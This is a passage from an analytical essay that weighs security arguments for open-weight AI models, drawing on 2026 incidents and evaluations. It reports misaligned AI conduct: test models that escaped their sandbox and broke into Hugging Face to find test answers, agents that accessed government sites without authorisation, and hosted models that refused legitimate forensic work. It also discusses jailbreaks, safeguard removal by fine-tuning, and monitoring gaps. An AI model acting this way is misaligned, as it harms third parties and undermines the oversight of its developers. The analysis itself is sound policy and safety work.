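Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July 2026, eight days before the letter. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI system got in through the software that processes datasets, collected credentials, and spread into several internal clusters over a weekend. The company found that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets, but saw no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. Hugging Face uses language models to separate security alerts from routine activity, which helped it notice the pattern of alerts that exposed the intrusion.

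The attacker left a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's team wanted AI agents to go through all of it to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. They first tried frontier models on commercial services, which meant submitting large amounts of real attack material. The providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

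The team switched to the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attack data nor the credentials in the log left the company's machines.

At that point Hugging Face didn't know what had attacked it, and thought it might be a closed model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model with none. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the attackers were its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals to measure their hacking ability, and was testing them in an environment with no direct internet access. The models got out through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. Forlini dates the attack to 9–13 July and reports that most of its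 roughly 17,600 actions failed.

The attacker in this famous case for open weights was a set of closed models whose own developer had switched off their safeguards, so the incident can't show how criminals use open-weight models. It does show that closed services can fail defenders when they most need them. Hugging Face has an obvious interest in saying so, since its business depends on hosting open models and it later signed the letter. But OpenAI's account confirms that the Hugging Face team was already using open models for containment and forensic work when the two companies made contact.

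Hugging Face drew a narrower lesson than many who cited the case. The company wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and it passed its experience on to the providers. The same guardrails would have hindered an attacker who submitted the same commands. The company recommended having a capable model vetted and ready on one's own machines before an incident. Rob Lee, a co-author of a post-mortem for security chiefs, gives the same advice in a post for the training organisation SANS, where he writes that the fallback should be a tested model rather than an exception process.

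The case also counts against the word "comparable" in the second premise. GLM-5.2 was much worse at hacking than the attacker. In a British government test that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 11 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. But Hugging Face's team needed a model to read logs, which is a different skill. The model had to be good enough at that and had to answer their requests, but it didn't have to match the attacker. If the US government had forbidden the release of any open-weight model better at hacking than GLM-5.2, the team would have lost nothing that week. A ban on Chinese models, which is closer to what officials were discussing, would have taken GLM-5.2 away from any American company in the same position.

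Hugging Face also had specialists and spare hardware, which most victims of an attack don't have. A commenter on the disclosure asked whether small organisations could do the same without an expensive server, and another replied that GLM-5.2 would run on four small desktop machines. A company without suitable hardware can rent an open-weight model from a hosting provider that doesn't block forensic work, but it then has to send its logs outside the company. The fourth premise is therefore true for organisations that prepare, and only partly true for the rest.

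### Trusted access

Developers of closed models offer a different solution, trusted access, in which they verify who a defender is and then provide a version of the model with fewer refusals. Ordinary guardrails depend mainly on the content of the request, and an investigator's request can look exactly like an attacker's. Trusted access also depends on who is asking, so it addresses what went wrong at Hugging Face. It can give defenders a stronger model than any available for download, too. Attackers gain nothing from it unless they deceive the developer during vetting or steal an account.

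If trusted access reached every defender, the security case for open weights would be weak, because defenders would have better models and attackers would not. PromptArmor, a security company, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both run such schemes. OpenAI's is called Trusted Access for Cyber. Some defenders are certainly getting frontier models, through these schemes or otherwise. Witts (2026), in *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”*, reported from a security conference in June that British government officials use them to find vulnerabilities in the government's own systems.

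But OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its scheme only after the attack. Hugging Face is one of the companies best known to the AI labs, so a regional hospital or a volunteer who maintains a small software library is unlikely to have been admitted earlier. OpenAI encouraged other defenders to apply, which helps those who read the announcement and have someone to complete the application. An organisation that first looks for help during an attack can't wait for approval. PromptArmor adds that the schemes often cover only some of a developer's models.

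Even perfect vetting would leave out some defenders, because trusted access requires sending data to the developer, and some organisations can't send logs that contain passwords or patient records. In this case, a Hugging Face team with access to OpenAI's models would have sent evidence of the attack to the company whose systems were carrying it out, though apparently neither company knew this yet. The developer can also change the terms or end the arrangement.

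When OpenAI announced the cause of the breach, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere" (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). Trusted access reaches only some defenders. Open weights come closer to reaching all of them, but they also reach every attacker. Trusted access seems better for planned work by organisations that a developer can identify, such as a software company checking its own code. Open weights are better in an emergency, for data that must stay in-house, and for defenders whom no developer knows about.

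The third premise was true in July 2026, but developers could make it less true by vetting more people more quickly, before anything goes wrong. That would weaken the case for releasing the most capable models much more than the case for keeping models like GLM-5.2 available.

### How far open models trail in hacking

Whether a release helps attackers more than defenders depends partly on what the released model can do. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) matched each leading open-weight model with the closed model that performed about as well and counted the months between their release dates. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

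AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, each needing a particular skill such as breaking weak encryption or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen were within reach of a technical person with little security experience, 25 suited an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February, a lag of four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

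For the second kind of test, AISI's experts built simulated networks in which a model must plan and carry out a whole attack without help. One, called "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and 32 steps, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other leading open model, did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months before it and was already behind the frontier in hacking at the time. The headline figure of 4 to 7 months is therefore the lag of GLM-5.2, the best open model at the time, and DeepSeek V4-Pro was further behind on long attacks.

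AISI also compared costs using the developers' advertised prices. Each row pairs an open-weight model with the closed model that performed similarly on the short tasks.

| Models compared (closed / open-weight) | Full run on the simulated network, US dollars | Short task that both always solved, US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 / GLM-5.2 | 85 / 46 | 15.17 / 6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 / DeepSeek V4-Pro | 85 / 1.19 | 12.50 / 0.28 |

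An attacker could make about seventy runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. The DeepSeek runs don't get as far, but an attacker with many badly defended targets to try may care more about the number of attempts than the skill in each. Defenders save the same money when they scan their own systems. AISI rented the open models from other hosts, so actual costs may differ.

AISI lists several limits of its study. AISI did not try hard to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimates them slightly. The simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, which makes them easier to attack than a well-run real network. AISI tested fewer networks than short tasks, so the seven-month figure rests on weaker evidence than the four-month one. The lag may also change, because in April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's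 Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded, and the study can't show whether open models will repeat those jumps on the same schedule.

### Tests of Kimi K3

Kimi K3 was the next open-weight model to test that schedule. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before the weights came out, and updated it on 12 August. The assessment puts K3 well behind the best American models and clearly ahead of GLM-5.2.

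On "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. Four closed models that were already publicly available had also completed it, the best two in six and seven of ten attempts. In the other test, ExploitBench, a model has to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The most serious outcome is full code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. K3 achieved this on none of the 41 tasks, while the best models achieved it on an average of 20. With credit for intermediate stages, K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent.

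The testers concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. They called the results preliminary. Moonshot's hosting setup limited them to a few tests, and their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability comes from ExploitBench alone.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports similar results from a copy of K3 that the firm ran itself. K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any challenge in Irregular's suite of multi-stage attacks. No publicly evaluated model had solved one by the end of 2025, and closed models began to do so in early 2026, so K3 was again months behind them. On Irregular's hardest suite, which tests whether models can find unknown flaws in real products, K3 made progress but solved nothing. Irregular's tests of Beam showed that a newer open model isn't always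 more dangerous.

The testers measured the gap between 17 steps and 28.5 with the American models' safeguards switched off, to see their full ability, but the public versions have them on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in any of the tests, and anyone with the weights could remove such refusals anyway. An attacker is choosing between a weaker model that helps and a stronger one that may refuse, so K3 can be more useful to that attacker than its scores suggest. Hugging Face's team, as defenders, faced the same choice and used the weaker model.

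K3's release raised the best hacking result from a freely available model from step 11 to step 17 within about two months of GLM-5.2. This is a real marginal risk, but a modest one compared with what the closed models could do. An analysis in Lawfare, written before K3 appeared, had already judged open-weight models "extremely useful" for coordinating several kinds of attack.

### What has happened outside the laboratory

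The predicted wave of attacks did not come at first. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. At that point, a supporter of the letter could fairly have said that defenders were using the new models faster than attackers were.

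Two months later Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on cyber defence, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Its staff found attackers using automated hacking frameworks, programs that let an AI model plan and carry out an attack step by step. Developers had built these for security teams to test their own networks. The agency said attacks had become cheaper and faster largely because of the spread of such frameworks, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The resellers sell access to closed models without the developer's permission.

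This is the best evidence so far that open-weight models are contributing to real attacks, but the NCSC didn't say how many attackers use them and how many use closed models. If most attackers buy illicit access to closed models, open weights add little, and closed developers have a problem with their own customers. If most use open models because they are cheap and nobody can cut them off, the releases matter a good deal. Developers' records can't settle the question, because a closed developer can study misuse only of its own service, and nobody keeps a central log of what people do with downloaded weights. Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic's figures leave out any attacker who has moved to an open model to avoid being watched.

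The agency's other findings are less troubling for the signatories. The attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness. Their tools are noisy and therefore easy to detect, though future ones may be stealthier. Good security practice would prevent nearly everything the NCSC had seen. A supporter of open weights can reply that the remedy is to fix passwords and exposed servers, which organisations should do whatever happens to models.

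That reply is good advice, but it doesn't support the premise that defenders gain more. An organisation that has left an old access key lying around for years is unlikely to be running its own language model to look for it. Cheap, continuous attacks do the most harm to organisations that have neglected basic security, which are often the least able to make use of a free model. A release therefore gives extra protection mostly to competent teams like Hugging Face's, while much of the extra harm falls on everyone else.

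### Finding, fixing and installing

A software flaw remains dangerous until the people who run the software have fixed it. First, somebody has to find the flaw. The software's maker then has to write a fix and check that it doesn't break anything else. Finally, every organisation that uses the software has to install the fix, often on machines it can't easily switch off. An attacker also has to find the flaw and then write an attack, but doesn't have to get a fix installed across all those organisations.

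AI speeds up these jobs unequally. Suppose, with invented figures, that either side needs 30 days to find a certain flaw. The maker then takes 20 days to write a fix and a customer takes 40 to install it, while the attacker takes 20 days to write an attack. The attacker is ready on day 50 and the customer is safe on day 90, so the customer is exposed for 40 days. If AI makes finding and writing ten times faster for both sides, but installing the fix still takes 40 days, the attacker is ready on day 5 and the customer is safe on day 45. The customer is still exposed for 40 days, even though both sides have the same model and the same speedup.

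There will also be more flaws to deal with, because finding them has become so much cheaper:

average number of unclosed flaws = flaws found per day × days each one stays open

If people find one flaw every ten days in the software a company uses, and the company takes 40 days to install each fix, it has four known, unfixed flaws on an average day. If they find one a day, it has 40. To get back to four, the company would have to install every fix within four days. In The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, tells organisations to prepare for such a surge of urgent updates.

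Another NCSC official, David Chismon, has explained why AI can't simply speed up installation too. He starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that "all offensive problems are technical problems, and all defensive problems are political problems." An attack either works or it doesn't, which gives an automated system a clear signal to learn from, and a failed attempt has few consequences. Defence often has no such signal. Defenders also work on live systems, where a bad fix can cause the outage it was meant to prevent, so a person has to weigh each change and answer for it. Chismon concludes, in Martin's report, that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can", at least for now. The clean-up at Hugging Face fits this description. AI agents read the log in hours, but the team still had to rebuild about a third of the company's infrastructure, according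 to SANS, because they couldn't tell leftover test code from malicious software.

Chismon was writing about AI in general, including closed models, and about the short term. Over a longer period, AI could help defenders more than attackers. A software maker can use a good model to find and remove flaws in new code before shipping it, so customers never have to patch them. The maker can search its source code as often as it likes, while an attacker often has to work without it. Old software also contains a limited number of flaws, and once everyone has patched a flaw, it is gone for good. This is the best argument for the signatories' optimism, and it is plausible, but it applies after customers have caught up with the backlog of patches.

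A head start matters more than equal access. In the invented example, if the maker and its customer had the faster model 60 days before the attacker, the customer would be safe on day 45 and the attacker ready on day 65, so the customer would never be exposed. The lag between closed and open models gives some defenders such a head start. By the time an open model reaches a given level of hacking ability, software makers with access to closed models have had 4 to 7 months to find the flaws it can find. The signatories could have used this argument, because the head start makes releasing a trailing model like GLM-5.2 much safer than the model's abilities alone would suggest. The argument weakens as the lag shrinks, and it fails for software whose makers never had access to the closed models.

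It also doesn't support an open release at the frontier. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that on 1 December 2026 the NCSC announced that two AI models had solved AISI's hardest simulated network, which had no planted flaws. The NCSC also urged organisations to expose less to the internet and to install fixes within hours. With a lag of 4 to 7 months from that date, an open-weight model of the same ability would arrive between April and July 2027. If a developer published one tomorrow, a hospital would get it on the same day as its attackers and would still have to install all the fixes.

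## The claim that openness makes models safer

The signatories compare open-weight models to open-source software. Anyone can read the code of open-source software, so people all over the world find and fix its flaws, and it can end up more secure than software whose code is private. They argue that open weights make AI models safer in the same way. In the letter that Nvidia published, the lesson of open-source software is that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity".

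This history is mostly right. But open code becomes secure because people can read it, find flaws, fix them and share the fixes. Model weights differ from code at each of these steps.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and two software flaws

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Only the key needs to be secret, because users can change a key in minutes, while replacing a system may take years. An enemy will eventually capture a machine or bribe a clerk, so a cipher that relies on a secret design will fail. Publishing the design also lets outsiders find weaknesses that its inventors missed. Banks rely on published encryption algorithms for both reasons.

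A case from 2024 shows open code working as the signatories describe. Andres Freund, a programmer at Microsoft, noticed that logging in to a test machine took half a second longer than it should. He traced the delay to XZ Utils, a small open-source tool for compressing files, and found that one of its maintainers had planted a backdoor in the two latest releases. Most organisations had not yet installed them. Freund could find the backdoor because he could inspect the software himself. With a closed product, he could have done little more than report the slow login to the vendor.

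Serious flaws can still go unreported in public code for decades, as Shellshock did. It was a flaw in Bash, the program that interprets typed commands on most Linux machines, and it let attackers run their own commands on many web servers. The code had been public since 1989, but nobody reported the flaw until September 2014, and attackers were using it within a day of the announcement. Nobody is obliged to inspect public code. Bengio and colleagues write in the *International AI Safety Report* that having more people study a model makes it more likely that someone will find a harmful flaw, but doesn't guarantee it.

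### How weights differ from code

Programmers write source code for other people to read, naming its parts and adding comments on what they do. A model's weights are unlabelled numbers, more like a compiled program, which a computer can run but a person can't follow. The model's closest equivalent to source code is its training data and training code, and developers of open-weight models usually keep both private. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that outsiders therefore can't reproduce such a model from scratch.

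Researchers can still learn something from a model's weights. In a field called interpretability, they look for patterns in the model's internal activity that correspond to concepts such as deception, and some developers use the results to supplement their safety tests. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a list of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, says it is still unclear how much practical value these techniques add beyond simpler ones.

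Flaws are also harder to locate in a model. Freund could trace a delay to specific parts of a program, but a model's flaw is a pattern of behaviour, such as giving dangerous advice when a request takes a certain form, and can't be traced to a line of code. Testers find such patterns by trying many inputs, which they can also do through a closed service. Having the weights helps because testers can try as many inputs as they like without the developer blocking them, and can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards a bad answer. Tse and colleagues add that testers can use the same tools as an attacker, making the tests more realistic. However, attackers gain just as much from having the weights, and Bengio and colleagues warn that open weights may help malicious users find flaws in similar closed models.

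Once programmers had located Shellshock, they could fix it by changing a small amount of code and then check that the rest of Bash still worked. A model has no wrong number to correct, so the usual repair is more training, which adjusts a great many weights at once and can change behaviour that nobody meant to touch. Özcan and colleagues cite a study in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it for something else. Standard tests often fail to detect the damage.

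The repair then has to reach the copies people are using. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its closed models, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version for everyone. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a better version but could not have replaced the copies people had already downloaded.

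Open-source programmers can't force anyone to install a patch either, but the people who run the software usually want it. Shellshock endangered server owners, so they had a good reason to update. A model that will write malware doesn't endanger the criminal who uses it, so the criminal has no reason to replace it with a version that refuses. The analogy therefore works for flaws that hurt a model's own users, such as the flattery in GPT-4o or a weakness that lets an outsider hijack a company's chatbot, but not for misuse, where the user is the attacker.

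Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a developer should assume that attackers know a system's design, but doesn't have to publish the model's weights. A company could publish its architecture, training methods and safety tests and still keep its weights private, just as a bank uses published encryption methods and keeps its keys secret. But weights are less suited to this approach than encryption keys, because the company can't quickly change them after a theft.

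A closed service relies on control over access as well as secrecy. Every request passes through the developer's computers, so the service's filters and monitoring would still stop many attacks even if everyone knew how they were built. The letter leaves out this control when it contrasts transparency with obscurity. A developer can publish the same filters along with the weights, but Casper and colleagues note that anyone running the model can trivially switch them off.

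This control is far from perfect. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI systems in commercial use, although they add that developers have made such attacks much harder. Gomes (2026) points out in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that fine-tuning can also strip the safeguards from a closed model if its developer sells fine-tuning as a service. Researchers did this to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than 20 cents. The developer can address this weakness by screening customers' data or by no longer selling fine-tuning.

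### What researchers have learned from weights

Good evidence supports the first half of the letter's claim, that open weights let outsiders examine models. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 21 open-weight models still refused harmful requests after tampering. Five were versions of Meta's Llama 3 that other research teams had hardened against tampering. Those teams had published the weights, so Hossain and colleagues could download and attack them directly.

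They scored each model from 0 to 1 on how fully it complied with harmful requests. To exclude attacks that simply wrecked the model, they counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning. Under the most effective attack, all 21 models scored above 0.74, including the five hardened ones. A closed service would not have allowed most of these attacks, and the public would have had only the original teams' word that their defences worked.

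In 2025, Anthropic tested more directly how much access helps. It trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with the weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model requests as a customer would, failed. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* has since announced an open replication of the model, so others can now practise on a similar one.

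This supports the signatories, with two qualifications. First, the successful teams also had the training data, which most developers of open-weight models withhold, so their success can't be attributed to the weights alone. Second, Anthropic gave the teams access without publishing the weights or the data. An auditor needs the weights, but an audit can succeed without their public release. The signatories' best reply is that a developer who chooses its auditors may leave out those it finds inconvenient, while publication lets researchers whom no company would have picked examine the model.

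Publishing weights also lets researchers study models they could never have trained themselves. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier. The interpretability company Goodfire, for example, used the weights to study the concepts R1 represents internally while it reasons.

### Knowing about models and making them safer

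The letter says that open weights allow a broad community to examine how models behave, identify vulnerabilities, develop safeguards, and improve the models over time. Examining models and finding their vulnerabilities produces knowledge, but whether the new safeguards make a model safer in use depends on who is running it.

Outsiders do develop safeguards, as the hardened versions of Llama 3 show. A hospital that runs an open-weight model for its patients can add the best of these and benefit as they improve. But someone who wants the model to misbehave can leave the safeguards out or train them away, and nobody can monitor what a downloaded copy does. Some models also have weak safeguards to begin with. The British and American testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards failed to stop it from attempting attacks.

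Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Years of public research on these models did not prevent this, because the people responsible did not want to use what it produced.

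The hardened Llama models suggest that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and test, though Amodei, writing for Anthropic, doubts this. Keeping those safeguards in place afterwards is difficult. A closed developer can take a method that outsiders invented on an open-weight model, build it into its own service, and route every customer's requests through it. Some of the safety that openness produces may therefore end up in closed models.

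Knowledge of a flaw can also do harm if nobody fixes it. Researchers who find a security flaw in software normally tell the maker privately and publish the details once there is a patch. They can also tell the developer of an open-weight model about a way around its safeguards, but the developer can't patch copies that people have already downloaded. Once the method is public, it will work on those copies for as long as people keep them.

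### Attempts to make safeguards last

The letter's claim would be much stronger if developers could build safeguards that survive a hostile user's attempts to remove them. Researchers mostly measure this tamper resistance by fine-tuning a model on harmful material and counting the steps until the safeguard fails. A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a small batch of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, anyone with enough steps and data can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make removal require more of both.

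Few developers of open-weight models publish tests in which they fine-tune a model for harm before release. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model whose developer had done so, OpenAI's gpt-oss. Without these results, a company that downloads a model can't tell whether a determined person would need an afternoon or a month to remove the model's safeguards.

A model trained to refuse still has the knowledge it refuses to share. Unlearning is meant to remove that knowledge from a finished model, usually through further training that disrupts how it processes a dangerous topic. The inventors of these methods often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues report that when other researchers attack the same methods, the best withstand several hundred steps. Methods that last longer tend to damage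 the model's general knowledge and fluency.

This is probably because training a finished model mostly hides the knowledge, so a little more training exposes it again. The gap between the inventors' results and everyone else's also supports the letter, because it became known only when outsiders could run their own attacks.

Another approach is to filter the training data so that the model never learns the material. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without documents about dangerous biology. A simple program checked each document for a list of technical terms. The stricter version of the filter dropped every document that contained two or more. A milder version sent some of those documents to a small AI classifier for a second check. More than 90 per cent of documents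 passed the first check, so even the two-stage filter used less than one per cent as much computing power as training.

The researchers tested the models on harmless biology that tends to accompany dangerous knowledge. To simulate an attack, they then trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had kept out. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training, and did as well as unfiltered models on unrelated subjects. Even fine-tuning on text from Wikipedia quickly undid the safeguards added after training, but it didn't bring back the filtered knowledge.

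Ten thousand steps is still not many. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and O'Brien and colleagues admit that an attacker equipped for a hundred steps could almost certainly run thousands more. They think getting the text to train on would be harder. The harmless dataset they used came from a project that had cost more than $200,000, and a dangerous one would take rarer expertise. That obstacle would shrink if someone assembled and shared such a dataset.

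Filtering also did not stop the models from answering well when the researchers gave them a scientific paper containing the answer. A safeguard added after training made this harder, but no combination of defences held up against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the paper. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper could also read it, so the model may not be adding much.

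It is less clear that the result carries over to bigger models. The models tested were small and had no training as chatbots, and the tests were mostly multiple-choice. Casper and colleagues cite a case where filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss, a far more capable model, though they suspect that the details of the method matter a good deal. Filtering also seems to work only for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training text. It doesn't reliably stop a model from being abusive or trying to help with a harmful request, since a model can pick up those tendencies almost anywhere in its training text.

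**Modular training.** A filtered model lacks the same knowledge for every user, including a vaccine researcher with a good reason to ask. With filtering, a developer who wants one version for the public and another for that researcher has to train two models, which is hardly affordable at the frontier. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026), a collaboration between AE Studio and Anthropic, presents a method for producing both versions in one training run.

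They add small modules to each layer of the model, one for each sensitive topic, alongside a large core that handles everything else. The output of a layer is

h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

where h_in is what the layer receives, E₁ is the core, and the other E's are the modules. Each m is 1 if that part is switched on and 0 if it is off, and the core is always on. When the training text is about virology, the core and the virology module work on it together. The module always learns from it, while the core learns from it only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). Most of what the model learns about virology therefore collects in the module, and the developer can delete it afterwards. With four topics, one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 possible versions of the model.

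The main experiment used an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rarely used programming language. Deleting a module removed the corresponding ability about as well as filtering the topic out of the training data, and did little harm to the model's other abilities. In further experiments on models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the method's results were close to those of filtering at every size.

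Modular training did better than filtering when the labels were incomplete, as they would be for text from the open web. With half of the training text unlabelled, the filtered model predicted text on the topics meant to be removed as well as an ordinary model does 85 per cent of the way through its training. The modular model predicted it only as well as an ordinary model does at 60 per cent. Roland and colleagues think that once a module begins to specialise, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from similar unlabelled text.

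But Roland and colleagues tested a much weaker attack than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. It fine-tuned the models on about half a million tokens, roughly 1/600 as much text, and they expect a better-equipped attacker to recover part of what they removed. They also do not know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, Anthropic calls the results preliminary and says it has not used the method in any production model and may never do so. Amodei nevertheless mentions the method as a promising way to make open-weight models safer.

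Roland and colleagues suggest that a developer could delete the sensitive modules before publishing the weights and keep the full model for vetted customers, a form of trusted access. Someone who downloaded the public version would have to train it on the missing subject, which takes far more work than removing its refusals.

Deleting a module before release would work better for some subjects than others. Anthropic warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly. Casper and colleagues give hacking as an example, because attackers and defenders use much the same skills, and they leave open whether filtering can limit attackers without also limiting defenders. Deleting the cybersecurity module would make an open model less dangerous, but it would also remove the ability that the signatories say defenders need.

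## The claim that closed models concentrate risk

In step 6, the signatories argue that keeping a model closed because it seems too dangerous to publish has dangers of its own. They say that people can breach or misuse closed models, that these models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that having only a few of them creates single points of failure. These problems have different remedies, and publishing weights fixes fewer of them than the signatories suggest.

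The signatories argue against "relying solely on closed models", which hardly anyone in the dispute recommends. Even Anthropic opposes a ban on open weights. But the argument still matters, because a rule against Chinese models would have pushed American companies somewhat toward relying on closed models alone.

### Breach and misuse

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with its strongest safeguards to date. Within three days, the US government had learned of a way around them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had used prompts to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

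The bypass gave an attacker very little. Anthropic found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. But Anthropic thinks no developer can make a model fully resistant, and it expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities at once. So the signatories are right that closed models are "not inherently safe", and Anthropic, a leading closed developer, agrees.

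Anthropic fixed the fault by training a better classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The new classifier blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, for every user at once, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

A breach can also mean theft of the weights, which gives one thief what publication would give everybody. The threat of theft does lower the marginal risk of a release. If a foreign intelligence agency will probably steal the model anyway, publishing it adds little to what that agency can do. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) similarly argues that keeping weights closed hinders less capable attackers but does little against anyone who can steal a model or pay to train one. The less capable attackers are far more numerous, however, and some of them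 now buy illicit access from resellers, which a developer can at least cut off. The risk of theft is therefore a good reason for closed developers to improve their security, but not to publish their weights.

### Failures that outsiders cannot see

In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed cases in which its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had exceeded their instructions. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that some had accessed government websites without authorisation. The owner of a website may notice an intruder, but can't tell from the outside whose agent it was or what it was trying to do. Hugging Face was in that position in July until OpenAI identified the attackers as its own models.

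Sometimes the developer doesn't know about an incident either. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth dated from January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August, when staff were assembling transcripts to share with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

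Safeguards can also fail unnoticed. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic had disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological misuse, which the company had not noticed earlier. A customer would have had no obvious way to discover the gap, because a request that gets through looks the same whether a classifier approved it or never checked it.

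The best evidence that outsiders see too little comes from METR's reviews of Anthropic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked from the internal version of the report. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of Anthropic's models causing a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions was low. But examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

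Open weights would not have exposed the misconfigured tests (which an outside partner had built), the classifier gap or the weak monitoring, because these were all faults in the systems around the models. Access to the weights helps when the fault is in the model, since outsiders can study how it behaves. But publishing weights makes it harder to find failures by searching transcripts. Anthropic could search 481 million transcripts because it had them, whereas each holder of an open-weight model can check only their own.

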